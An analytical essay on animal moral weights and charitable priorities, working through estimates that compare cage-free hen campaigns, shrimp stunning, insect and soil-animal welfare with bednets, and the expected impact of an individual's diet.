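Tomasik thinks averaging is fine when the uncertainty is only about facts. Suppose you have already decided that what matters is the amount of activity in certain pleasure centres of the brain. The figure for one human is 1, and scientists tell you that the figure for two elephants is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. The elephants' average is 1.25, which favours them, and this time there is no equally good argument for favouring the human, because brain activity is a fixed unit.

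When the uncertainty is between moral theories, he thinks no such unit exists. Multiplying every value in a theory by 1,000 doesn't change what the theory recommends, but it gives that theory 1,000 times the influence on an average. One remedy is to set the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0 on every theory, which makes the human and the two elephants come out equal. But this rule would probably favor selfishness for someone torn between egoism and concern for all animals, because it is much easier to bring one's own life close to its best than to do the same for every animal on Earth. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) defends taking averages across moral theories, but only "when it is possible to do so".

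Shiller concludes that the Moral Weight Project mostly avoids the problem. It assumes one moral theory, hedonism, and its models differ on a factual question about how traits and neurons relate to the intensity of feelings. One of the 2023 models rested on a moral claim about higher and lower pleasures, but he says that removing it would hardly change the results. His defence assumes there is a fact about how intensely a chicken can suffer. Tomasik and Shulman think that deciding which states count as suffering is partly a moral judgement. If they are right, some of the project's uncertainty is moral. This worry is more serious for insects than for chickens, whose brains and behaviour are much more like ours.

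The defence also applies only to the welfare ranges. Averaging over the chance that hedonism is false, or that humans have higher moral status, again requires comparing moral theories.

Some arguments for animal charities do this implicitly. In a multiplier argument, someone claims that helping animals would be over 100 times as good as helping people if certain assumptions are true, so a donor should help animals unless she gives those assumptions less than a 1% chance. The same reasoning can favor switching between two identical charities, even though switching gains nothing. Suppose each charity independently has an even chance of producing 1 or 1,000 units of good per dollar. Each is then, on average, about 250.5 times as good as the other.

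Nick Laing quotes an example with animals in the comments on Shiller's post. In the example, hedonism has an even chance of being true. If it is true, a dollar does 500 units of good for animals and 1 for people. If it is false, a dollar does 1 unit of good for animals and 1,000 for people. Global health therefore has the higher expected value, at 500.5 units per dollar compared with 250.5 for animals.

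Shiller replies that the units have to mean the same thing in both cases. Most people who reject hedonism still think pain is bad for the same reasons hedonists do, and add other goods such as personal flourishing. Relieving the animals' pain should therefore still be worth 500. With that correction, global health comes out ahead by only 500.5 to 500, and that lead depends on the assumption that flourishing makes the human benefit 1,000 times as large. If it made the benefit ten times as large, in line with Rethink Priorities' allowance for goods other than pleasure, helping the animals would come out ahead by 500 to 5.5. So multiplier arguments are invalid as they stand, but correcting them doesn't automatically favour people.

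It is harder to find a shared unit for moral status. If Kagan is right and unitarians are wrong, it isn't clear whether a hen's pain matters less than unitarians believe or a person's pain matters more. The choice of unit matters more when the possible discount is larger. With even odds between equal status and a tenfold discount, a chicken whose welfare range is 0.33 gets a weight of 0.18 if we use humans as the unit and 0.06 if we use chickens. If the discount is a millionfold instead, the weights are about 0.17 and less than a millionth.

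## Should charitable money go to animals before people?

To get from a moral weight to a decision about money, a donor also has to know what each charity achieves per dollar.

### Karnofsky's sum

In his 2016 essay "Worldview Diversification", Karnofsky made a rough comparison between cage-free campaigns and the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets. He estimated that the campaigns spared over 200 hens from cages for each dollar, and supposed that each hen got two years of life that was 25% better. The sum goes like this:

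1. 200 hens × 2 years × 0.25 = 100 hen-years per dollar, so a hen-year costs one cent. A hen-year here means an improvement worth as much to a hen as a whole extra year of good life.
2. GiveWell estimated at the time that the Against Malaria Foundation could prevent the loss of one year of human life for about $100.
3. $100 ÷ $0.01 = 10,000. If a hen's year counted for as much as a person's, the campaigns would do 10,000 times as much good per dollar.

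The campaigns' advantage over bednets is 10,000 multiplied by a chicken's moral weight. At a weight of 0.33 they do 3,300 times as much good per dollar as bednets, at 0.01 they do 100 times as much, and at 0.001 they do 10 times as much. The two are equal at a weight of 0.0001. On these figures, a donor who prefers bednets on grounds of welfare has to believe that one person counts for more than 10,000 chickens. Even if the weight of 0.33 is reduced tenfold for friendship and knowledge and a further hundredfold for status, to 0.00033, the campaigns still do 3.3 times as much good per dollar.

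### Hens per dollar now

Those prices did not last. In 2023, Emily Oehlsen, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on global health and wellbeing, explained that the figure of 200 hens came from a quick calculation based on the first successes of several US campaigns. Open Philanthropy had since funded many of the best opportunities, and she thought the remaining ones were considerably weaker.

Newer estimates are about twenty times lower. In the comments on Rethink Priorities' *Cross cause fund our first distribution round*, Duffy says her team combined two estimates for The Humane League, one of the main groups that run these campaigns. Animal Charity Evaluators estimated that the group's cage-free work in 2025 helped 11 hens per dollar (range 2 to 44). The Humane League reported only 2 hens per dollar between 2015 and 2024, but didn't count hens who benefit because a campaign makes a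 company change sooner. Duffy's team assumed that including those hens would raise the number 6 to 15 times, then cut the result by 70% because an additional dollar probably helps fewer hens than past dollars did. Combining this adjusted figure with Animal Charity Evaluators' estimate gave 10 hens per dollar (range 3.6 to 29).

The 70% cut and the allowance for speed are both rough guesses. Grilo pointed out that a campaign that brings forward the end of a company's transition, but not its start, achieves only half as much as one that brings forward both. He also thought the figure from Animal Charity Evaluators needed a separate discount, because it averages over everything The Humane League spent on cage-free work, while a new donor needs to know what the next dollar will do.

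The human side of the comparison has changed less. In November 2025, GiveWell set its funding threshold at programmes it expects to be at least eight times as cost-effective as a fixed benchmark. People often quote a separate figure of about $5,000 for saving a child's life through a top charity. If the child lives another 50 years, that again comes to about $100 per year of life.

With 10 hens per dollar and Karnofsky's other assumptions, a hen-year costs 20 cents, and the break-even weight rises from 0.0001 to 0.002:

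| Weight of a chicken | Advantage of campaigns, 200 hens per dollar | Advantage of campaigns, 10 hens per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 (Rethink Priorities' 2023 median) | 3,300 | 165 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 5 |
| 0.0026 (neuron ratio) | 26 | 1.3 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.05 |

For a donor who weights animals by neuron count, the case for helping hens before people used to be clear, but the two are now nearly tied. At a weight of 0.001 per hen, people come first. The break-even weight falls from about 0.006 at 3.6 hens per dollar to about 0.0007 at 29 hens per dollar.

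Karnofsky's other inputs are just as open to doubt. Commercial hens live for about a year and a half, so his figure of two years is slightly high. He assumes that life in an aviary is 25% better than life in a cage, but nobody has measured the difference. If it is only 5%, every advantage in the last column falls by a factor of five, and a moral weight of 0.01 gives a tie.

### Do companies keep their promises?

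Cage-free pledges help hens only once companies change their suppliers. According to Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026), companies had fulfilled 92% of the pledges with deadlines in 2024 or earlier. The figure comes from the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of groups that campaign for these pledges. It counts pledges rather than hens, so a small café chain can count as much as a supermarket. Coefficient Giving expects the share to fall as the 2025 deadlines come due. Some companies also need more pressure after they pledge. For example, activists protested at a Radisson hotel after the company missed its deadline.

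Campaigners can also be optimistic about how many animals they will help. In 2025 France's largest chicken producer, LDC, promised better standards for its two leading brands by 2028. The French group L214, which had led the campaign, estimated that this would help up to 400 million chickens a year. Coefficient Giving put the figure at 165 million for LDC and the German retailer Edeka together.

Errors of this size matter less than the choice of moral weight. If an estimate assumed that companies would keep every promise and they kept only half, the break-even weight would double, from 0.002 to 0.004, whereas the weights that people defend differ by a factor of several hundred.

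### A thousandfold advantage and a 17% share

Ariel Simnegar, an effective altruist who did not work on animals professionally, used this arithmetic to challenge Open Philanthropy in 2023. Simnegar argued from Rethink Priorities' moral weights that cage-free campaigns were on average about 1,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. By this estimate, even a new campaign that was only a tenth as cost-effective as the average would still be 100 times as cost-effective as bednets. Yet animals had received an average of only 17% of Open Philanthropy's near-term funding, which is meant to help people and animals alive now or soon. Simnegar wanted that share to grow over several years until it approached a majority.

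Simnegar said that anyone who resists putting animals first needs to discount them a thousandfold. They could hold that pleasure and pain make up only 0.1% of human welfare, that a unit of human welfare counts 1,000 times as much as an animal's, or combine a hundredfold discount of one kind with a tenfold discount of the other. Simnegar found all of these hard to believe. On the first view, a world where hundreds of people drown in lava could be good overall because one person has extraordinary love and knowledge. In a poll of effective altruists, most respondents said they would give up years of extreme good to avoid one day of that kind of pain.

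Simnegar also offered a version of the argument without philosophy. He supposed that $5,000 can either spare 50,000 hens serious suffering for a year or give one person a lifetime of love and friendship. If hurting a chicken is roughly comparable to hurting a person, the hens seem to have the better claim. The example still works at 10 hens per dollar, since $5,000 would reach 50,000 hens.

The thousandfold figure is harder to defend. Oehlsen calculated that it implies moving a hen from the old conditions to the reformed ones for 0.85 years is worth a full year of human life. With Karnofsky's 25% improvement and a weight of 0.33, a hen would need about 12 years in the reformed conditions to match a human year, 14 times as long. Most of that difference comes from treating a caged hen's pain as much further below neutral than a healthy year is above it. Someone can therefore accept the weight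 of 0.33 without accepting the thousandfold figure. If the advantage is a more modest 165, a hundredfold discount leaves the campaigns ahead by a factor of only 1.65, which is well within the error of the estimates.

Open Philanthropy's own estimate of the gap was "within one order of magnitude, not three". Oehlsen did not reveal which side came out ahead. She gave three reasons for the difference:

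- The next grant for farm animals was about a fifth as cost-effective as the average in the research behind the larger figure.
- Open Philanthropy did not treat animals' worst experiences as being so far below neutral.
- It used lower moral weights than Rethink Priorities.

The first reason reduces 1,000 to 200, so the other two must together reduce it by a further factor of at least 20. Her organisation was unsure of all these inputs, and she thought a tenfold gap in either direction could easily be due to error.

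Her third reason drew the most criticism. Open Philanthropy had paid Rethink Priorities $315,500 in 2021 for research on moral weights, partly to help it choose between causes, and then did not use the results. Its own weights drew on older work by Muehlhauser, who had since called his numbers "extremely made up". Shulman defended the decision not to use the results, saying that research can be worth buying even if it shifts a budget only slightly, and that nobody should expect a funder to redirect billions because of one report. This answers the charge of inconsistency well, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether Open Philanthropy's lower weights were right. Oehlsen declined to publish them for fear that readers would take them too seriously.

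A funder that gives to its best opportunities first should expect the gap in value between helping animals and helping people to close as it uses those opportunities up. The price of helping a hen has risen about twentyfold since Karnofsky wrote that the two were unlikely to be about equally good uses of money.

### Why a funder might not follow the highest estimate

Open Philanthropy reached its 17% through worldview diversification, Karnofsky's name for giving substantial money to each of several plausible sets of values and beliefs, rather than by comparing hens with people. Oehlsen explained that each area had its own minimum standard for grants, and that nobody had tested whether the standards were consistent with each other.

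Suppose a funder with $100 million thinks a chicken's moral weight is equally likely to be 0.33 or zero. If bednets score 1 per dollar, hens score 165 on the first view and zero on the second, for an average of 82.5. A funder that follows the average gives everything to hens. A funder that diversifies might give $50 million to hens and $50 million to bednets. If chickens turn out not to matter, half of its money has still saved children, but measured by the average, the even split does only about half as much good as giving everything to hens.

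Whether the sacrifice is worthwhile depends partly on how far one trusts the average, which uses a human as its unit. Using a chicken as the unit instead could reverse the result. Karnofsky also had practical reasons for working in many areas. A funder that does so already has the staff to change direction when its views change, can use what it learns in one area to improve its work in another, and can advise more donors. Karnofsky also thought that spending everything on animals would badly damage Open Philanthropy's influence on other philanthropists.

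Simnegar granted much of this but denied that it justified an animal share of 17%. Simnegar argued that a majority for animals would still leave plenty of money for people. Open Philanthropy had also given most of its long-term funding to risks from AI in 2017, 2019 and 2021, when many thoughtful people doubted those risks, and donors had not left. I find Simnegar more convincing here. Diversification is a reason to divide the money, but giving animals 50% would diversify it just as well as giving them 17%.

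Diminishing returns are a stronger reason to be cautious about increasing the share quickly. A field with few organisations can run out of good projects if its budget doubles in a year. Simnegar accepted this and so proposed increasing the share over several years. At the time, Amanda Hungerford, who worked on Open Philanthropy's farm animal grants, said her team was turning down projects that could probably do a lot of good.

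In October 2024 the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, held a debate on whether an extra $100 million would be better spent on animal welfare than on global health. Most of the users who voted leaned towards animals. People who cared about the question were the most likely to vote, so the result is weak evidence of what effective altruists in general think, and it isn't evidence that animal welfare is the better use of the money. The result fits a 2019 survey in which the movement's leaders said, on average, that animals should get most near-term resources over the next five years. Committed effective altruists have for some time favoured spending a much larger share on animals than the largest funder does.

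### The meals of the people saved

A child saved from malaria may eat animal products for fifty years, some of them from factory farms. Effective altruists call this the meat-eater problem, and it appears to count against saving lives.

The size of the effect is easy to work out for a given diet. Suppose the person eats five factory-farmed broilers a year (an invented figure). Each bird lives about six weeks, so this comes to 30 weeks of broiler life per year. If the birds are on average halfway down the negative part of their range and a chicken's weight is 0.33, the harm is

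0.5 × 0.33 × 30/52 ≈ 0.095,

or about a tenth of the value of a healthy human year. At 30 birds a year, the harm comes to more than half of that value. At a weight of 0.01, it is less than 2% even on the heavier diet.

The harm to animals eaten by the person saved rarely affects a donor's choice between bednets and cage-free campaigns. It looks large only at moral weights where cage-free campaigns already do far more good than bednets. At the break-even weight of 0.002, eating five broilers a year takes away less than a thousandth of the good that the bednet does. The harm matters more to someone deciding whether saving lives is good at all, but other indirect effects are then hard to ignore. The person saved will also work, look after relatives and perhaps have children. Parents often have fewer children when they expect more of them to survive, so saving one life may add less than one person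 to the population.

Many people would object to the calculation itself, on the grounds that a sick child has a claim to treatment whatever she may later eat, and that the people who cage chickens are responsible for the chickens' suffering. A utilitarian can't dismiss that suffering on those grounds, but should be as suspicious of programmes that make poor people richer as of those that save lives, since richer people eat more meat.

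Campaigns for animals have indirect effects as well. Hens in different housing need different amounts of feed, which changes how much land farmers use and how many small creatures live in the soil. Grilo suspects that the effect on these creatures, whether good or bad, could be larger than the benefit to the hens. Rethink Priorities' model for dividing donations leaves out indirect effects of every kind, according to its *Frequently asked questions*, but the organization hopes to add them.

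### Where the money goes in 2026

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is much larger than it was when Simnegar wrote. It directed over $1 billion in 2025, over 50% more than in 2024, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Over $400 million of its grants in 2025 went to improving the lives of people and farm animals combined. If animals still got 17% of that, their share would be about $68 million.

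For 2026 the funder has set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations, a little over 10% of its expected giving. This is close to Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan, which proposed about 10% for straightforward charity of this kind and a "substantial allocation" of no fixed size for farm animals. The funder now compares its human programmes directly, and estimates that GiveWell's threshold is about as demanding as its own for global health. It is less systematic across causes. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes in the letter that it tries to equalise the value of the last dollar within areas and "sometimes across" them, and that different worldviews still compete for some of the same money.

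Rethink Priorities (2026) has tried to make the comparison openly. In May it launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among eight funds for global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. As Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* explains, the model works in four steps:

1. Researchers estimate what each fund achieves in its own terms, such as years of human life saved or years of chicken suffering averted.
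2. They define a set of worldviews, each with its own moral weights, attitude to risk and degree of trust in predictions about the distant future.
3. Each worldview converts the estimates into a score for every fund.
4. The worldviews share out an imaginary $200 million in steps of $2 million, and a fund's score falls each time it receives money.

The model combines conflicting worldviews in several ways and averages the results. One method treats the worldviews as delegates bargaining in a parliament, so a cause can't get the whole budget just because one worldview assigns it enormous value.

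A commenter on the launch put animals' share at 46%. Another reader felt that giving animals about 2.5 times as much as global health was too much. Rethink Priorities answers that many of its worldviews give animals substantial weight, and that some animal charities help very large numbers cheaply, with results that are easier to observe than those of work on future catastrophes. Animals don't get everything because the model gives real weight to the possibility that they matter very little, some worldviews place great importance on future generations, and global health charities can put more money to good use.

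Laing renewed his complaint about the researchers. He asked the AI model Claude to rank the interests of the team listed on the website, and concluded from its answer that half had been strong advocates for animals and none had a special interest in global health. Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, replied that these were not the main contributors and that the project's leader had begun her career in effective altruism as a global health researcher. He asked critics to name specific inputs they thought were wrong, since all the inputs are public. Laing's worry is reasonable for a model with so many judgement calls. But a donor who distrusts the fund's weights can enter different ones in its online tool, the Donor Compass, and see how the division changes, while Open Philanthropy's critics had no similar option in 2023.

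The fund is still tiny, with a first distribution of just over $700,000. It would also run into practical limits if it grew. Laing says 13% of its money goes to the EA Animal Welfare Fund, which would be $26 million of the hypothetical $200 million. The Animal Welfare Fund approved about $2.5 million in the second half of 2025, though a pause in grantmaking had slowed it down.

New donors may soon test those limits in practice. Bollard (2026), in *The AI Windfall*, expects much more money from people enriched by the AI industry, whose first gifts came this year. He thinks the money could end cages and crates across Europe and the Americas and start to end them elsewhere, which would help about 10 billion animals alive at any time. It could also replace fast-growing broiler breeds. About 80% of farmed vertebrates are in Asia, where advocates have had far less support.

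Bollard expects money to stop being the movement's main constraint and skilled people to become scarcer. When he left law school, an animal group offered him $42,000 a year and a law firm offered $160,000. Higher salaries would attract more people like him, but they would also raise the cost of each campaign. He also worries about discipline, and quotes a colleague's warning against plans to buy the meat company Tyson Foods and grow cultivated meat on the Moon.

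A large increase in donations should therefore lower the number of hens that the next dollar helps. Donors who give a chicken a moral weight of 0.33 have little reason for concern, because the number could fall to a hundredth of its present level and helping hens would still do slightly more good than helping people. At a weight of 0.01, bednets would be an equally good choice if the number fell to a fifth of its present level.

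## Do shrimp and insects outweigh everything else?

Even a tiny moral weight produces a large total if there are enough animals. A kilogram of mealworm food takes about 10,000 mealworms, according to Astral Codex Ten's *I Will Not Eat The Bugs*. Someone who gave a mealworm a thousandth of a chicken's moral weight would count that kilogram as ten chickens, before adjusting for lifespan.

Farms hold about 230 billion shrimp at any time. Rethink Priorities' *Insects raised for food and feed* estimates that farms also raise 1 to 1.2 trillion insects a year, with 79 to 94 billion alive on an average day. *Challenges in farmed insect welfare* reports that the yearly figure could pass 8 trillion by 2030. People eat few of these insects. Open Philanthropy points out that most become feed for farmed fish and chickens, so insect farms supply factory farms rather than replace them.

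The table shows the number of animals alive at one time multiplied by each of three sets of weights. The chicken count is the FAO's figure for 2023. Each result is the number of people whose welfare ranges would add up to the same total.

| Animals alive at one time | 2023 medians | Fischer's book | Neuron counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion chickens | 9 billion people | 11 billion people | 70 million people |
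| 230 billion shrimp | 7 billion | 18 billion | 270,000 |
| 87 billion insects | 1 billion | 6 billion | 11,000 |

The shrimp weights are 0.031, 0.08 and about one in a million. The 0.08 is the product of two estimates. The book puts the chance that shrimp are sentient at 0.40, according to Grilo (2026) in *Are you overestimating the importance of the probability of sentience?*, and Rethink Priorities uses a welfare range of 0.20 for shrimp if they are sentient. Fischer has also reported a mean of 0.27, which would make the shrimp total 62 billion people.

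The figures in the insect row are even rougher. The first two use the weights for black soldier flies, but farmers usually kill these flies as larvae, and the book gives no weight for these larvae.

Farmed shrimp together count for more than twice as much as all of humanity under the book's weights, but only as much as the people of one medium-sized city when weighted by neuron count. These totals measure how much welfare the shrimp could have, not how bad their lives are.

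Buhler (2026) argues in *Discussions of (p)sentience of small animals miss the point* that people should debate shrimp's welfare range rather than, as they usually do, whether shrimp are sentient. Someone could be certain that shrimp feel pain and still think they feel too little of it for their numbers to make up the difference. The figures support him, since the book's probability of sentience is only 2.4 times higher for pigs than for shrimp, whereas the welfare range of a sentient shrimp could be 0.20 or, by neuron count, about 170,000 times smaller than that.

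Derek Shiller replied that a small brain is a good reason to doubt that shrimp feel anything, but a weaker reason to think they feel only a little. He suspects the badness of pain depends on its effects on the animal, such as how fully it takes over attention. Grilo thinks of pain as more like a physical quantity, which would be smaller in a smaller brain, and no experiment has yet shown which view is right.

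### The case for stunning shrimp

The Shrimp Welfare Project gives shrimp producers electrical stunners, so that the animals lose consciousness before they die instead of suffocating in air. Each stunner costs the charity $55,000, and the producer agrees to stun at least 120 million shrimp a year. That is about 2,200 shrimp per dollar in the first year, or about 11,000 per dollar if the producer uses the machine for five years. A dollar spent on cage-free campaigns helps around 10 hens.

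Some supporters conclude that this is the most effective charity in the world. But a hen gains more than a year outside a cage, while a shrimp is spared only its last minutes of suffering. Suppose, with an invented figure, that stunning spares each shrimp ten minutes at the very bottom of its welfare range:

1. 11,000 shrimp × 10 minutes is about 76 days of the worst pain per dollar.
2. At a weight of 0.08, and if the worst state is as bad as full health is good, avoiding those 76 days is worth about 6 days of healthy human life.
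3. A healthy human year therefore costs about $60, compared with roughly $100 for bednets.
4. Ten hens who each get two years that are 25% better gain five hen-years. At the book's weight of 0.40, these are worth two healthy human years per dollar, about 120 times as much as the stunning.

So the large number of shrimp isn't enough to put stunning first. Its supporters also need to believe that suffocating is far worse than full health is good, as many people believe about extreme pain. If suffocating were a thousand times as bad as full health is good, stunning would do about eight times as much good per dollar as the cage-free campaign, provided that caged hens suffer nothing comparable.

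In a comment on Buhler's essay, Grilo estimates that the stunning programme has been between 0.00000168 and 1.68 million times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. The whole range comes from assuming that moral weight is proportional to neuron count raised to a power, and varying that power from 0 to 2. At a power of 1, the programme and the top charities are almost equally cost-effective. A donor who relies on the top of the range is relying almost entirely on a power that nobody can justify from evidence.

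Slaughter also accounts for only a small part of shrimp's suffering. Rethink Priorities' *Quantifying and prioritizing shrimp welfare threats* estimates that the average farmed shrimp spends the equivalent of 157 hours in disabling pain, with a plausible range of 28 to 356. Crowding, ammonia in the water and low oxygen cause the most pain. Improving water quality might therefore help each shrimp more than stunning does, though a charity can deliver and count stunners more easily.

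Some people in the animal movement do not welcome the shift. *Science, Suffering, and Shrimp* (Velzeboer, 2025) reviews the evidence that shrimp have experiences. Matt Ball, who published the review, complained that shrimp advocacy had raised more in a few months than the chicken advocacy group One Step for Animals had received in over 11 years. *The shrimp bet*, a sceptical essay, emphasises an experiment in which whiteleg shrimp did not groom an injured spot. One reply is that animals in pain may instead withdraw, guard the injury or eat less. That is a fair answer to one negative result, but positive evidence for this species is still lacking.

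### When insects beat chickens

In 2025 the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck built a model, which Rethink Priorities calls a Moral Parliament Tool, for dividing money among chickens, fish, shrimp and insects. She assumed that a dollar helps 50 chickens, 1,500 shrimp or 1,000 insects, so it helps 20 times as many insects as chickens. That advantage shrinks to about 8.5 times because insects are less likely to be sentient and projects to help them are less proven. Someone who maximises expected value should therefore help insects if a chicken's welfare range is less than about 8.5 times an insect's, and chickens if it is more.

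Rethink Priorities' ranges give moral weights of 0.46 for a chicken and 0.20 for an insect. The ratio is 2.3, so on these figures a dollar does more good spent on insects. Its purely neurophysiological estimates are 0.037 and 0.00057, a ratio of 65, which favors spending on chickens. If a dollar reached only 10 chickens, the ratio above which spending on chickens does more good would be about 42, and neither result would change.

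Changing the attitude to risk made less difference than changing the weights. Even strongly risk-averse worldviews favoured shrimp and insects if they used Rethink Priorities' ranges, and chickens came first at every level of risk aversion under the neurophysiological ranges. When Clatterbuck represented both sets of worldviews equally, most ways of combining them divided the money among several kinds of animal. Shrimp won a ranked vote for a single winner, while a rule that protects the least satisfied worldview gave all the money to chickens.

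### Aversion to risk can favour either side

Risk aversion does reverse the ranking in an earlier analysis. In *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience* (2023), Clatterbuck imagines that shrimp have a 10% chance of being sentient, and that the same money can raise the welfare of either 100 million shrimp from −0.01 to 0 each or 1,000 people from 10 to 50 each.

| | Total if shrimp are sentient | Total if they aren't | Expected value | Risk-weighted value |
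|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −990,000 | 10,000 | −90,000 | −180,000 |
| Help the people | −950,000 | 50,000 | −50,000 | −140,000 |
| Help the shrimp | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The last column describes someone who especially wants to avoid the worst outcomes. It starts with the worse total and adds the difference between the two totals, multiplied by the square of the better one's probability (0.81 instead of 0.9). This strengthens the case for helping shrimp, because the worst outcome is that 100 million shrimp suffer and nobody helps them.

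Other people mainly want to avoid achieving nothing. Clatterbuck's example is Jane, a philanthropist who moves millions of dollars from malnourished children to farmed insects, even though she is 99% sure that the insects aren't sentient and the money will be wasted. We can represent this worry by applying the same squaring to the good that each action does. Helping the people adds 40,000 for certain. Helping the shrimp adds a million with a probability of 0.1, which is 100,000 on average but only 10,000 after squaring the probability, so helping the people ranks higher.

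A donor may also dislike acting on very uncertain probabilities. Clatterbuck would consider probabilities from 0.75 to 1 that chickens are sentient, and from 0.05 to 0.75 that shrimp are. This donor should help chickens or people, or fund research on shrimp.

In Clatterbuck's 2023 comparison, helping chickens ranks above helping shrimp or people on expected value and under both the worst-case and futility-averse rules, because chickens are numerous and probably sentient. She and Fischer developed the argument about risk in *Navigating Uncertainty about Sentience* (*Ethics*, 2024). On this argument, a donor can put people or chickens first without claiming that their pain matters more than equal pain in a shrimp.

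### Down into the soil

Farmed animals are a tiny fraction of all animals. Grilo uses an estimate of about 490 quintillion nematodes (microscopic worms) in the world's soil, or 60 billion for every person. Nematodes therefore outweigh humanity in total moral weight unless each counts for less than one 60-billionth of a person.

If moral weight is proportional to neuron count, shrimp carry very little weight in total, but nematodes still carry a lot. Each nematode has a few hundred neurons, and Grilo calculates that soil nematodes together have 169 times as many as all humans. Adding ants, termites, springtails and mites brings the figure to 253. But if moral weight rises with the square of each animal's neuron count, all the nematodes together have less moral weight than 10,000 people.

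Insects and other small wild animals matter to the case for chicken welfare reforms because the reforms change how much farmland the birds' feed takes up. *Chicken welfare reforms may be beneficial or harmful* (Grilo, 2025) estimates that cage-free reforms change the welfare of wild arthropods, such as insects and mites, 3.39 times as much as they improve the welfare of hens. For broiler reforms, the figure is 46.2. Grilo doesn't know whether the change is good or bad. His later figures, which include nematodes and use a power of 0.5, put the effect of cage-free campaigns on soil animals at over 1,000 times the benefit to hens. He is therefore roughly agnostic about whether the campaigns improve animal welfare overall.

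Grilo has also included bacteria, which have no neurons, by assuming that welfare is proportional to the energy an organism uses at rest, raised to some power. Under this model, soil bacteria and similar microbes matter 64 billion times as much as humanity if the power is 0.5, but only about two millionths as much if it is 1.5. A commenter objected that energy use may correlate with welfare only because animals with more neurons use more energy, in which case the formula would not apply to bacteria. Grilo replied that this may well be right and that he has very little confidence in the model.

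### Does this refute the method?

Open Philanthropy notes that people have long used insect suffering as a reductio, arguing that if helping chickens commits us to helping insects, we shouldn't start helping chickens. Soil organisms make this argument stronger. Depending on a guessed exponent, the same method can rank bacteria billions of times above humanity or far below it, so it isn't measuring anything in their case.

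Part of the problem is that people guess numbers that sound small but aren't small enough to offset how many animals there are. Suppose someone gives nematodes a 1% chance of being sentient and, if they are, a thousandth of a human's moral weight. Both guesses sound cautious, though neither is based on a measurement. Together they imply that soil nematodes matter 600,000 times as much as all living people.

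But a critic who rejects the whole method has to say which step fails. We also add up welfare when we conclude that saving a thousand people is better than saving one, and without any weights we could not compare a hen with a child. It is easier to defend using the method for chickens but not for nematodes or bacteria. The book's weight for a chicken is about 150 times the neuron ratio, but some campaigns look worthwhile at either weight. Estimates for nematodes and bacteria differ so much that multiplying them by a population gives a donor no useful guidance. Shrimp are harder to place, since their weights differ by a factor of about 70,000.

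### Should we ignore small probabilities?

Another response is to keep the weights but not let very unlikely possibilities determine a decision. Clatterbuck suggests that very low probabilities are often so uncertain that it may be a mistake to trade them off against ever larger payoffs. This fits how most people react to Jane, and it would keep the argument from extending to bacteria.

Ignoring small probabilities doesn't rule out shrimp, because neither 0.40 nor 0.10 is small. It may not rule out nematodes either. Grilo calculates that driving 10 kilometres in Britain without a seatbelt causes a death with a probability of about one in 73 million, and people wear seatbelts anyway. Buhler answered that this may just be habit. A better reply is that the estimate of road risk comes from accident records, while a 1% chance of nematode sentience comes from somebody's intuition. Still, any cut-off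 is somewhat arbitrary, and many risks that are negligible one at a time add up.

Caution about causing harm creates an even bigger problem. Michael St. Jules points out that if we give extra weight to making things worse, possible harm to wild invertebrates counts against nearly every reform for farm animals, and similar reasoning may count against doing anything at all. He thinks "bracketing" can sometimes help, which means setting aside any group when we have no idea whether an action helps or harms it. A cage-free campaign could then go ahead because it helps hens. But the campaign may still affect soil animals, and bracketing gives no reason to think that its total effect is good.

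The approach in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2025) would be to ask whether a precaution is proportionate to the risk, instead of multiplying the probability of sentience by the number of animals. Stunning shrimp seems to pass this test easily, since it is cheap and shrimp are realistic candidates for sentience. The test is useful to a government setting rules for farms, but less useful to a donor who must choose between shrimp and hens.

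### Should we accept it?

The philosopher Jeff Sebo calls this result the "rebugnant conclusion". It should be taken seriously, because the beings who matter most could be too small for us to notice. Accepting it doesn't require moving all the money to the smallest animals, since nobody knows whether a nematode's life is good or bad, or how to improve it. The sensible response might be to fund research on those questions.

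Even in choosing what to research, there is no obvious point at which to stop considering smaller organisms. Grilo used to recommend studying how to help soil animals, but grew more pessimistic because the effects on microorganisms might be larger. Someone who follows him can't say with confidence that ending factory farming would be good. That conclusion is very hard to accept on the basis of figures in which Grilo himself has little confidence.

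Fischer has come to take insects seriously, but he doesn't go that far. In *The Case for Insect Consciousness* (2025), he recalls that for years he argued against insect pain more often than for it. He now regrets suggesting that the case for insects is a gamble on huge numbers. In *Caring about Bugs Isn't Weird* (2025), he says that most of the entomologists he has met would rather kill insects painlessly if they can, because they have watched insects closely. He doesn't want to switch from one cause to another because of speculative models, and would give invertebrates at most about 10% of the money spent on animals in the near term. That would be $25–30 million, which he thinks is already more than the organisations working on invertebrates could use well.

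## Is the moral case for eating fewer animal products overstated?

Someone can agree that factory farming is a terrible wrong and still doubt that their own diet matters. Ending factory farming would help billions of animals, but one person's change of diet affects a few at most, and perhaps none. They may also suspect that a small donation would do more good than years of avoiding meat, or that advocates haven't been honest about the downsides of giving it up.

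### Does one purchase change anything?

A supermarket sells thousands of chickens, and no farmer will ever hear that one customer bought lentils instead. Singer, Norcross and Kagan accept this and answer with expected value. Suppose a butcher orders another 50 chickens after every 50th sale. A customer who buys one has a 1 in 50 chance of triggering the order, so the expected effect is

1/50 × 50 = 1 chicken.

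The expected effect of giving up chicken doesn't depend on the size of the batch. Norcross imagines an industry that responds only when 10,000 people give up chicken, each of whom used to eat 25 birds a year. Each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering a response that spares 250,000 birds a year. The expected effect is again 25 birds a year, the number that person would have eaten.

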